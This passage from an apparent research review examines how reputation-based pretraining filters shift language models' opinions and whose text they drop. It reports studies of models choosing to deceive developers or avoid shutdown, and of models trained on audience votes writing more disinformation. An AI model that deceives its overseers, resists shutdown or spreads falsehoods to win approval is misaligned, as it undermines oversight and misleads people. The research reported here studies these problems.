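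Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The most notable shift came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. This shift was 6 points on a 20-point scale, but most were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa's social score moved by 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and by 0.64 after training on news. Its economic score moved by 0.90 after Reddit text and by 0.61 after news. Giving the model more partisan text, or more passes through it, did not push it to the extremes.

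Reddit text thus moved social opinions more than twice as far as news did. We can infer little from this about OpenAI's karma filter, which kept the pages Reddit users linked to rather than what they wrote. The political compass is also a rough measure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticism of its unclear scoring, vague statements and focus on Western debates.

Selecting people by their habits on social media can also affect a model's opinions. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) describes training four models on posts from different types of user. On average, their answers then matched human opinions better on the SimBench benchmark. A model that other researchers had already trained to imitate human thinking did not improve or got slightly worse.

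Governments can also influence the text that models learn from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that media coordinated by the Chinese state appear in language models' training data. After the researchers trained an open model further on such media, its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more positive. They did not test a filter, but a link-based one might not help, since a graph doesn't show whether the sites that endorse an outlet are independent of it.

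### Training on the messages an audience prefers

Votes can also reward particular ways of saying things, regardless of the author. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by having models write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two messages on each subject, and 20 simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, voted for one of them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

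Approval and honesty often conflicted. After the second kind of training, Qwen3-8B's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of contests, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing, when the figure in the news story was at least 78. Election disinformation rose by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in both models tested. The share of Qwen3-8B's campaign messages with populist appeals also rose, from 26.7% to about 30%.

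Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became more popular. Winning votes therefore doesn't always require more falsehoods. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the votes.

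This differs from filtering because the voters chose between two messages by the same model on the same subject, so their votes could not favour one author or community over another. A filter based on upvotes could have a similar effect if readers reward exaggeration, but it would also depend on who wrote each text and who saw it. It also matters that the voters were simulated, though real people agreed with them to some extent. In a human test of Llama's sales pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

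### How much survives later training

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it on example conversations and then on people's preferences between answers. If this *post-training* removes a filter's effect on the model's values, the effect will matter less to users.

In the experiment with tweets, more training on instructions helped only partly. For the Llama model trained on short popular posts, Xing and colleagues increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to about 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. Even with the most effective treatment, the model remained 17.3 points below the original on the science questions, and its compliance risk was 17.4 points higher than the original's, down from 27.4 points higher before the extra training. Xing and colleagues do not report whether the personality scores recovered.

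Feng and colleagues found small differences after a narrower kind of tuning, in which they trained each version of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the order reversed, with scores of 85.1 and 86.9. The political text therefore still made a difference of 1.8 points in each case, although this kind of tuning is not meant to change a model's opinions.

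#### Controlled pretraining

The best evidence on persistence comes from Tice and colleagues, because they varied the text during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, and tested them with questions about what an AI system should do in a difficult situation. Each question had two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time.

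When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, the rate fell to 31%. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents. This shows that a filter can substantially change a model's answers by changing which topics are in its training data. Tice and colleagues intended this change, but a reputation filter could have a similar effect by accident if some topics attract more endorsements than others.

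Another model was trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well, which made up about 1% of the total. It chose the misaligned option 9% of the time. The researchers had based these documents on the test questions, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions that no document was based on.

All the models then received the same post-training on over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The difference created in pretraining therefore persisted, although it was smaller than before.

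A model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option 51% of the time before post-training, but less often than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A filter's effect can therefore reverse after post-training, so testing only the pretrained model could mislead developers.

#### Political opinions in finished models

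In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the same persistence in existing models. They compared the stances of three model families on eight policy issues with the stances in their training data. The average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3, the only family with data available from every stage, the correlation was already about 0.91 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after training on conversations.

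These correlations don't show that the data caused the opinions. The stances in the four pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so each model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. The datasets were selected by different methods, but all leaned the same way on the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the choice of method has little effect on the overall political direction, though it can change how strongly a dataset favors one side on particular issues.

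The Pile had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four datasets, at 2.55, compared with 1.77 for Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset. The Pile's builders selected web pages partly by their resemblance to pages with enough Reddit karma. But The Pile also includes many other sources, so the difference can't be attributed to selection by karma.

Post-training has its own political slant. In Olmo 3's conversation data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, although only 2.6% of the documents had either leaning. If a filter had made the pretraining data more conservative, post-training might have hidden the change.

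#### When post-training overrides earlier influences

*Value Drifts* (2025) provides more evidence that the conversations matter. It reports that training on example conversations largely sets a model's values, and that later training on commonly used preference data changes them little because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the researchers built preference data with a larger difference in values, training on it could override what the model had learned from the conversations. A developer who knows about an unwanted effect on a model's values may therefore be able to correct it with such data, but ordinary preference data may not correct it.

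The tools used in post-training can also inherit values from pretraining. A *reward model* is a language model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer, often to use its scores in training a chat model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In one test, the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships.

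The difference appeared even when the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on identical preference data, and they traced it to the pretrained models. It also persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. But Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their training text, so these results don't show that the choice of text caused the difference.

A pretraining effect may also appear only after later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial data, by varying how many misaligned responses a model saw in pretraining and then training it to misbehave on one narrow task. On the hardest task, raising the misaligned share of pretraining examples from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled how often the misbehaviour spread to other areas, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference. Two models with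 the same opinions after pretraining might therefore respond differently to the same later training, so a developer comparing filters would have to test the models after that training too.

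## Audits of whose text existing filters keep and drop

A filter can change a model's values by changing whose text the model is trained on. Researchers can check whose text the filter keeps, without training a model, by doing an *audit*. They run the filter on text by authors they know something about and compare how much it keeps from each group. Suitable text is hard to find because most web pages carry little information about who wrote them.

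### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools had published in their newspapers between 2010 and 2019, and matched each school's location to official figures on its area. They also rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, with OpenWebText (an open copy of WebText) among its examples of good text, and used it to score every article between 0 and 1.

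Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average. A regression on 968 schools estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Any one of these differences went with an average score 1 point (0.01) higher: an urban population share 14 percentage points higher, 17 percentage points more adults with degrees, home values twice as high, or four times as many students. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, so not every marker of privilege went with a higher score.

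These effects are modest, but they can add up. Suppose a school in a wholly urban county has four times as many students as one in a wholly rural county, nearby homes cost four times as much, and the share of adults with degrees is 40 percentage points higher. The regression then predicts that the urban school's text will score about 0.12 higher. Under GPT-3's filtering rule, a document that scores 0.42 has a 1.6% chance of being kept and one that scores 0.30 has a 0.8% chance, so a gap of this size can nearly double a document's chances.

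Together, though, the factors explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. The students' choice of topic seems to matter more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

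The filter's scores were only weakly related to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 9,900 articles from news outlets rated as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). With that many articles, this p-value implies that the shares of the two groups passing any cut-off would have differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on which question the student had answered. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

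A filter like this can therefore change the mix of authors without making the text more accurate. The effects may differ in size for adult writers, since the sample contains only amateur journalism from schools that used the same website template.

### Occupations on the wider web

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the method to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used software to extract each owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other social role. They then ran ten filters on another randomly chosen page from each site. Four only detect whether a page is in English, one applies rules about features such as length and repetition, and five rate text by how closely it resembles an approved collection.

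Real pipelines use different cut-offs, so Lucy and colleagues looked at two extremes. In the first, a filter keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and in the second, it removes only the bottom 10%. A filter with no preference between groups would keep 10% of every group's pages in the first case and remove 10% in the second.

The classifier closest to a reputation filter learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept 43% of game developers' pages in the first scenario and removed 31% of home inspectors' pages in the second. The next table compares it with three others. All four used the same bad examples and differed only in their good ones, so the differences between rows come from the choice of good examples.

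| Source of good examples | Most kept when only the top tenth survives | Most removed when only the bottom tenth goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27%, realtors 26% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30%, co-writers 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24%, crafters 24% |
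| Wikipedia itself | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20%, "mommas" 20% |
| GPT-3's mixture | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37%, game designers 36% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24%, real estate agents 23% |

Game developers are near the top only when the good examples include pages linked from Reddit. Home inspectors do badly in every row, so Reddit links can't be the main reason for their low ranking, although the two classifiers that used those links removed more of their pages. Many home inspectors' sites are probably short advertisements for local services, which look unlike any of the approved collections.

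The differences between occupations mostly reflect the subjects of the pages. The Reddit-based classifier kept 32% of pages from news and media sites and 20% from software and data sites, and removed 20% of pages from real estate sites. When Lucy and colleagues looked only at pages that used a lot of an occupation's own vocabulary, the favoured occupations scored even higher, while those at the bottom scored the same or lower. A game developer who writes about gardening would presumably lose most of the advantage. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations also scored lower under all five classifiers and similarity scores, but this relationship was weak.

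The filters didn't always favour the powerful. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' under every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The rule-based filter removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Part of the gap arises because most pages on low-scoring subjects, such as online shops, belong to organisations. But even within a subject, individuals' pages did better under every filter except the classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

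A country's gross domestic product did not significantly predict its pages' scores either. But several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. Subject explains part of this, since 29% of the sites from Eastern Asia fell into a single low-scoring cluster about product quality and equipment. However, the English detectors still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers controlled for subject and length. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and others contain product, personal or place names that the detectors misclassify as another language.

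Developers usually apply several filters in sequence, so a language filter may already have removed a site that a quality classifier would accept. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and did not measure how much text the filters remove together.

### From imitations back to the votes

None of the filters in these two audits used vote counts. At most, they approximated endorsement by scoring a page's wording, and those scores may exaggerate some of the endorsers' preferences and miss others.

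These audits also can't separate the effect of the votes from everything else that distinguishes the good examples from random web pages. A page could enter OpenWebText only if someone had posted it on Reddit, so a classifier trained on OpenWebText would have learned what people post there even if the votes had been random. To isolate the effect of the votes, an auditor would have to compare the authors of posted pages that reached 3 karma with those of posted pages that didn't. This effect is even harder to isolate for GPT-3's classifier because Wikipedia and books supplied most of its good examples.

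The text that passed the karma rule can be checked directly. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest, with 1.5% each, and most of the other leading domains were also British or American news outlets. This helps explain why news sites do so well under the imitations. It is less clear how much of the concentration is due to the votes, because they don't give the same figure for unfiltered web pages or for all the links posted on Reddit.

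They also cite a 2016 survey of Reddit's users, of whom 71% were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. These figures are ten years old and describe the site's users in general, who may differ from those who vote. More importantly, the voters did not write the pages they voted on, and may have shared articles by people quite unlike themselves.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, give a reason not to guess a filter's effects from its audience's demographics. They trained a classifier to recognise text resembling OpenWebText, ran it over samples of Common Crawl, and counted the mentions of named people that it removed. The classifier removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Among people with origins in formerly colonised countries, the figures were 42.6% for men and 33.4% for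 women. Women's share of all mentions therefore rose from about 21% to 25%, even though the votes used to select OpenWebText's pages came from a mostly male site. But the audit counted people mentioned in the text, not its authors, and an article about a woman may be by a man.

The same classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the filtered text. News coverage of crime, war and sex may be part of the reason, since word lists can flag a sentence that only reports on them.

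### Subjects and formats under current filters

The DCLM classifier, whose examples of good text include upvoted Reddit answers, is the main descendant of these filters still in use. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) audited its effect on subject matter in *Organize the Web*. They sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They then compared the mix before and after filtering with each of two classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, the latter of which imitates a language model's grades for educational value.

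Both filters increased the shares of politics, health, science and history to some degree. DCLM's classifier kept far more pages about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's did, and far more comment sections and creative writing. Game developers also did well under the Reddit-based classifier in *AboutMe*, but Wettig and colleagues did not test whether the Reddit examples were responsible for DCLM's result. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports a similar narrowing between 50,000 documents from before FineWeb-Edu's filter and 50,000 from after it. The filter strongly favoured education and history, and reduced business, entertainment and travel.

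Wettig and colleagues tested whether these shifts explain why the filters produce better models. They drew random pages in the same proportions of topics and formats that each filter had produced, and trained billion-parameter models on them. Copying the proportions alone achieved 84% of the filter's average benefit for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DCLM's classifier, so most of the DCLM classifier's benefit comes from selecting among pages of the same topic and format. When the researchers fixed the mix of topics and formats in advance and used the DCLM classifier only to select pages within each category, the average score rose from 55.1% to 56.1%. A developer can therefore use this classifier without accepting the mix of topics and formats it would otherwise produce.

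*Olmo 3* also uses a classifier that counts Reddit answers among its good examples. But it ranks each page only against others on the same topic before deciding how much of each tier to use, so a realtor's page is compared mainly with other pages about homes. Ranking by topic can't correct for differences between authors who write about the same thing, such as a large property portal and a local agent.

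Filters that use no endorsements can be just as uneven. *QuRating* (2024) reports an audit of a language model's quality ratings on the same websites as *AboutMe*, again keeping the top tenth. Under one criterion, the ratings kept 48% of associate professors' pages and 1% of pages by people who called themselves "mummy". The Reddit-based classifier kept less than 48% of the pages for every occupation. Replacing votes with a model's judgement may change which groups gain, but it doesn't necessarily make the selection more even.

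### Dialects and minority groups

Filters can separate groups by how they write as well as by what they write about. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. They ran 16 filters on web pages that software had identified as either African American Language or the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained using Wikipedia, whose articles are in mainstream English.

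The researchers also estimated how much African American Language survives in finished datasets.

| Dataset | How its builders selected it | Share of documents in African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Reddit links with at least 3 karma | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | Mainly rules and removal of duplicates | 0.03% |
| DCLM | Classifier trained partly on upvoted answers | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb, filtered for educational value | 0.0009% |

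FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, so comparing them is close to a before-and-after test. The educational filter reduced the share about thirtyfold. OpenWebText, which used karma directly as a filter, has about the same share as FineWeb. This gives no sign that karma filtering specifically lowers the share, but the two datasets come from different sources, and their shares don't show what text was available to select.

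The shares are rough. The software that identified the texts was designed for tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample of texts it had identified in another dataset, C4, they saw features of African American Language in fewer than half. They judged that 51% of the C4 texts with these features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and some of the rest were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Deas and colleagues therefore warn that including more text of this kind would not necessarily represent the community better.

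Filters against harmful content can also remove text about minorities, and a pipeline may apply them alongside a reputation filter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four such filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A widely used list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It also flagged 99% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from Reddit forums banned for abuse, flagged only 0.4% of those sentences. HateBERT is the closest of the four to a reputation filter because it learned from posts in banned communities rather than from a list of words.

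Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the rate for all flagged text may be lower. Still, much of the removed text seems to have been harmless, and a developer who audits only the reputation filter would miss this loss.

### Languages and politics

Most of these audits cover only English, but developers also need to filter text in other languages, for which they often have few endorsed examples. One solution is to transfer a classifier from English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that such classifiers performed as well as multilingual ones built without English models and introduced no English-centred bias.

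However, the scores shifted for languages that were absent from the classifiers' training. With a single cut-off for all languages, this shift could let through too much text in one language and too little in another, even if the classifiers ranked text well within each language. Ostendorff found that DCLM's English classifier gave far higher scores to the median non-English host, which shows how large the shift can be without adaptation. A separate cut-off for each language would avoid the resulting imbalance.

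School newspapers in counties that leaned Democratic tended to score higher under the rebuilt GPT-3 filter. But this is a simple correlation. American cities are more Democratic, and according to the regression, their school newspapers score higher for other reasons. The filter may have responded to urban subjects and styles rather than to political opinions.

In figures from Ceron and colleagues, two Olmo 3 pretraining datasets lean less to the left than RefinedWeb, which its builders filtered mainly with rules. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.27 to 1 in RefinedWeb. The ratio was 1.77 in Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset, whose classifier learned partly from Reddit answers, and 1.66 in the smaller, more strictly filtered dataset for the last part of pretraining. If the liberal leanings of Reddit's users reached training data through imitation classifiers, we would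 expect datasets filtered this way to lean further left than others.

The datasets also drew on different sources, so a filter could have moved its own pool to the left without making it the most left-leaning of the group. In a test, Ceron and colleagues' method missed 41% of left-leaning news articles and 25% of right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may all be higher. Measuring the same pool before and after filtering, as Wettig and colleagues did for topics, would isolate a filter's political effect.

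## Who loses out in working reputation systems

Audits can show that a filter drops more of one group's text, but not why readers endorsed that group less. Readers may be biased against its members, and its members may also post less often, have joined later or write worse. Vote counts alone can't distinguish these causes. Experiments can isolate bias by showing people the same account or paper with one detail changed, and they have found large effects on follows, votes and peer reviews. Records from the programming site Stack Overflow and from Wikipedia suggest that much of the gap between groups also comes from how much people contribute and from each platform's rules.

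### Following back one's own party

Homophily in a social graph doesn't prove that people prefer others like themselves. Two supporters of a party may follow each other because they live in the same city, share a hobby, or got the same recommendation from the platform. *Shared Partisanship Dramatically Increases Social Tie Formation in a Twitter Field Experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2020) tested the preference directly. The researchers created eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary people's, with descriptions that differed only in which party the person supported and how strongly. They found users who had retweeted the news channels MSNBC or Fox News, and estimated each user's party from the websites they shared. They randomly assigned each of 842 users to be followed by an account from the user's own party or the other party, and recorded who followed back.

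Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party, a gap of 9.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points. These figures imply follow-back rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference, and whether the account supported its party strongly or mildly made no detectable difference.

The two-group example of PageRank used invented endorsement rates, but this experiment provides a measured one. Suppose that 80% of a platform's users support one party and 20% the other, that they come across accounts at random, and that they endorse their own side at three times the rate. Of every 100 accounts that a member of the larger party meets, 80 belong to the same party, and the member endorses these at three times the rate of the other 20. The smaller party therefore gets 20/(240 + 20),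 or 7.7%, of the larger party's endorsements. Likewise, the smaller party gives 43% of its endorsements to its own members. If restarts are spread evenly across all users, the smaller party's share of the total PageRank is 13.6%, the same as with the invented rates. If every seed is in the larger party, the smaller party's share is 9.3%.

When two parties are the same size, only the choice of seeds changes how the score is split between them. If all the seeds are in one party, the other gets 37% of the score instead of half.

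These figures probably overstate the effect for most endorsements. The users in the experiment had shared partisan news, and the accounts they saw stated their party openly and gave little else to judge them by. Someone who links to a recipe or stars a software project may have no idea how its author votes. On the other hand, the users didn't choose which accounts they met in the experiment. Elsewhere, people mostly meet others like themselves, which adds to the homophily.

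*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* attributes part of the political sorting on the platform to users who block accounts from the opposing party. A score that subtracted blocks from follows, as EigenTrust subtracts bad downloads from good ones, could therefore widen the gap in scores between a minority party and the majority.

### One early vote

Votes on a post also depend on the votes it already has. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral showed this on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months to see how readers judged comments when only the displayed score differed.

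According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, an artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Negative ratings had no such lasting effect because readers tended to correct them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a final rating depends partly on where it started.

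A boost of this size matters most near a cut-off. If scores follow the log-normal distribution from the two-group example and a filter keeps the top 10%, raising a comment's score by a quarter lifts its chance of passing from 10% to 14.5%. Under a rule like WebText's, which required 3 karma, one extra vote can determine whether an item passes, even if no later voter copies it.

This is mostly noise rather than bias against any group, and an author's good and bad luck should even out over hundreds of posts. It becomes a bias if the first people to see a post are usually the author's friends or followers, because established members then start most of their posts with an upvote that newcomers don't get. The effect also varied by topic and by whether readers were seeing the opinions of friends or enemies, so its size will differ between communities.

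The asymmetry between positive and negative ratings makes a vote count easier to push up than down. The experiment also supports the assumption behind the entrenchment calculation, that people endorse what already scores well. But it measured how people respond to a single comment's rating, and they could respond more or less strongly to an author's or a community's overall standing.

### The same paper under two names

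Readers usually know who wrote what they are judging. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much that matters, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two economists at the same institute. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Nobody could look up the authors, because Smith and Inoua had not yet posted or presented the paper.

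The cleanest comparison comes from the 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name, which appeared only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

The paper was thus more than twice as likely to avoid a recommendation to reject under the famous name as under the unknown one. Avoiding that recommendation brings a paper close to publication at this journal, which eventually publishes 93% of the papers its editor sends back for revision. Reviewers also gave it higher marks under Smith's name on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions.

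The name also affected how many people agreed to read the paper. When the invitation named Smith, 31% of those invited accepted, compared with 22% when it named Inoua. A raw count of endorsements depends partly on the number of readers, so even if both groups had liked the paper equally, the famous author would have collected about 40% more.

Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua, the unknown author, had written the paper were milder than those who found out later. With this self-selection included, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. People on the web can usually see the author's name when they choose what to read, so having few readers may hurt an unknown writer more than having harsh ones.

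It is less clear how well these numbers generalize, because the experiment used one paper, one field and one pair of names, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case. The names also differ in more than fame, and a single pair can't rule out that some reviewers reacted to what they guessed about the authors' backgrounds. The reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study, though not what it was testing.

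Relying on the name may be reasonable, since papers by laureates are probably better than average. But reviews written this way partly reflect what the reviewer already believed about the author. A filter that adds up such endorsements and also weights the author's standing would count the same fame twice.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked for a similar effect in ordinary practice, using 21,535 papers from 71 computer science conferences. Some conferences show reviewers the authors' names and others hide them. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see names, after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. The review policies were not assigned at random, so the conferences may differ in other ways that affect newcomers. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment and covers thousands of authors.

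### Reputation points on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions and earn reputation points from other users' votes. Because the site also records what each person contributes, researchers can study how much of a gap in reputation comes from the votes. May, Wachs and Hannak (2018), in *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow*, collected profiles of users with at least 100 points and inferred their gender from names and locations. They kept only users whose gender two programs agreed on. This left 10,571 women, and they randomly chose an equal number of men.

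Women averaged 942 points, 55% of the men's average of 1,703. The median woman had 73% as many points as the median man. The gap in averages was larger because men were over-represented among the users with the highest scores.

Men had also posted more answers, an average of 39.8 compared with 19.5 for women, while women had asked slightly more questions, 16.4 compared with 13.5. Men's accounts were about seven months older. May and colleagues used a method that economists developed to study pay gaps, which estimates how much of the reputation gap would remain if both groups had the same activity, account age and other recorded traits. They applied it to the logarithm of reputation so that a few enormous scores wouldn't dominate.

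These traits accounted for 89% of the gap. The number of answers was by far the most important, followed by account age. Biased voting might explain the other 11%, along with anything else the data don't record. On the original scale, this unexplained part means that a typical woman with the same record as a typical man would have about 3.5% fewer points. May and colleagues conclude that discrimination plays a limited part.

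That average hides a pattern among the most active users. In a regression with the same kinds of controls, posting 10% more answers went with about 4.5% more reputation for women and 5.8% more for men. Biased voting could cause this, but so could differences in the answers. For instance, people who answer first usually get more votes, and some subjects have larger audiences. The regression controlled for each user's broad programming community, but not for the speed or quality of individual answers.

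The 11% may also understate unfair treatment. If women post fewer answers because they expect a hostile response, the method counts the loss as a difference in activity. In earlier interviews that May and colleagues cite, women mentioned the community's intimidating size and a fear of not being qualified enough. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up before reaching 100 points.

The site's scoring rule had a larger measurable effect than the unexplained part of the gap. At the time of the study, an upvote earned 10 points on an answer but 5 on a question. Questions had also earned 10 until 2010, when the founders halved the reward because they considered answers more valuable. May and colleagues recalculated everyone's score with 10 points for both. Women's average score rose from 55% to 71% of men's, and the median woman moved from 27% below the median man to 16% above.

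Anyone who builds a reputation score has to decide how much each kind of endorsement counts. Here, changing that decision while keeping the votes the same reversed which group's typical member ranked higher. The top of the distribution remained mostly male, however, so a filter with a strict cut-off would still favour men under either rule.

### Newcomers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and other editors decide whether to keep the change. The number of active editors on the English version peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues asked in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012) whether the site was attracting worse newcomers or treating good ones worse than before.

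To separate the two, they had experienced editors rate the first contributions of about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The software hid the dates so that raters couldn't be harsher on one period than another. The share of newcomers who were at least trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level.

Other editors began to undo, or *revert*, more of these well-meaning newcomers' work just after the newcomers' share had stabilised. They reverted the first work of 6.1% of them in early 2006 and 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share of newcomers still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, so the exact values are uncertain, but the share who kept editing stayed low for years.

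The figures don't prove that editors were biased against new names. The raters' good group included well-meaning newcomers whose work was not useful, and articles had become longer and more complete, which made it harder to add something worth keeping. After reading the edits, Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most rejections came from misunderstandings of the community's rules. They suspect that in earlier years someone would have repaired such an edit instead of removing it.

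#### What the automated tools did

Editors had begun to use software that finds suspicious changes and lets a person reject them with one click. Some programs, called bots, reject changes automatically. Among good newcomers whose work was undone, the share who had it undone with such tools rose from zero to 40% between 2006 and 2010.

Faster review of edits seems to have reduced discussion with newcomers. Wikipedia's custom is that an editor whose change is removed should raise the matter on the article's discussion page, and the person who removed it should reply. In 2010, editors who had reverted a newcomer by hand replied 56% of the time, compared with 7% for users of Huggle, a program built for judging edits as fast as possible. Bots never replied, although hundreds of newcomers tried to talk to them.

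In a regression on 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those whose first work was reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying. A revert made with an automated tool was associated with a much larger drop, but the estimate is so imprecise that the additional drop could be anywhere from negligible to almost total. A second regression, on 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, gave a more precise estimate, with tool use roughly halving the odds again. But that sample includes vandals, whom the tools are supposed to drive away.

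Reverts in the first session can't directly explain most of the decline. Even if nobody whose first work was reverted had ever come back, the rise in first-session reverts from 6.1% to 18.2% would have lowered the survival rate only from 25.6% to 22.3%, about 3 of the 14 points lost. Deleted articles, later rejections and the general tone of the site may account for some of the rest. Survival also fell over the years among newcomers who had the same experience in their first session, so something else was changing.

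Those who stayed also had more influence over the rules. Contributors with longer records were less likely to have their changes to policy pages reverted, and such reverts became more likely over time. The community adopted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006.

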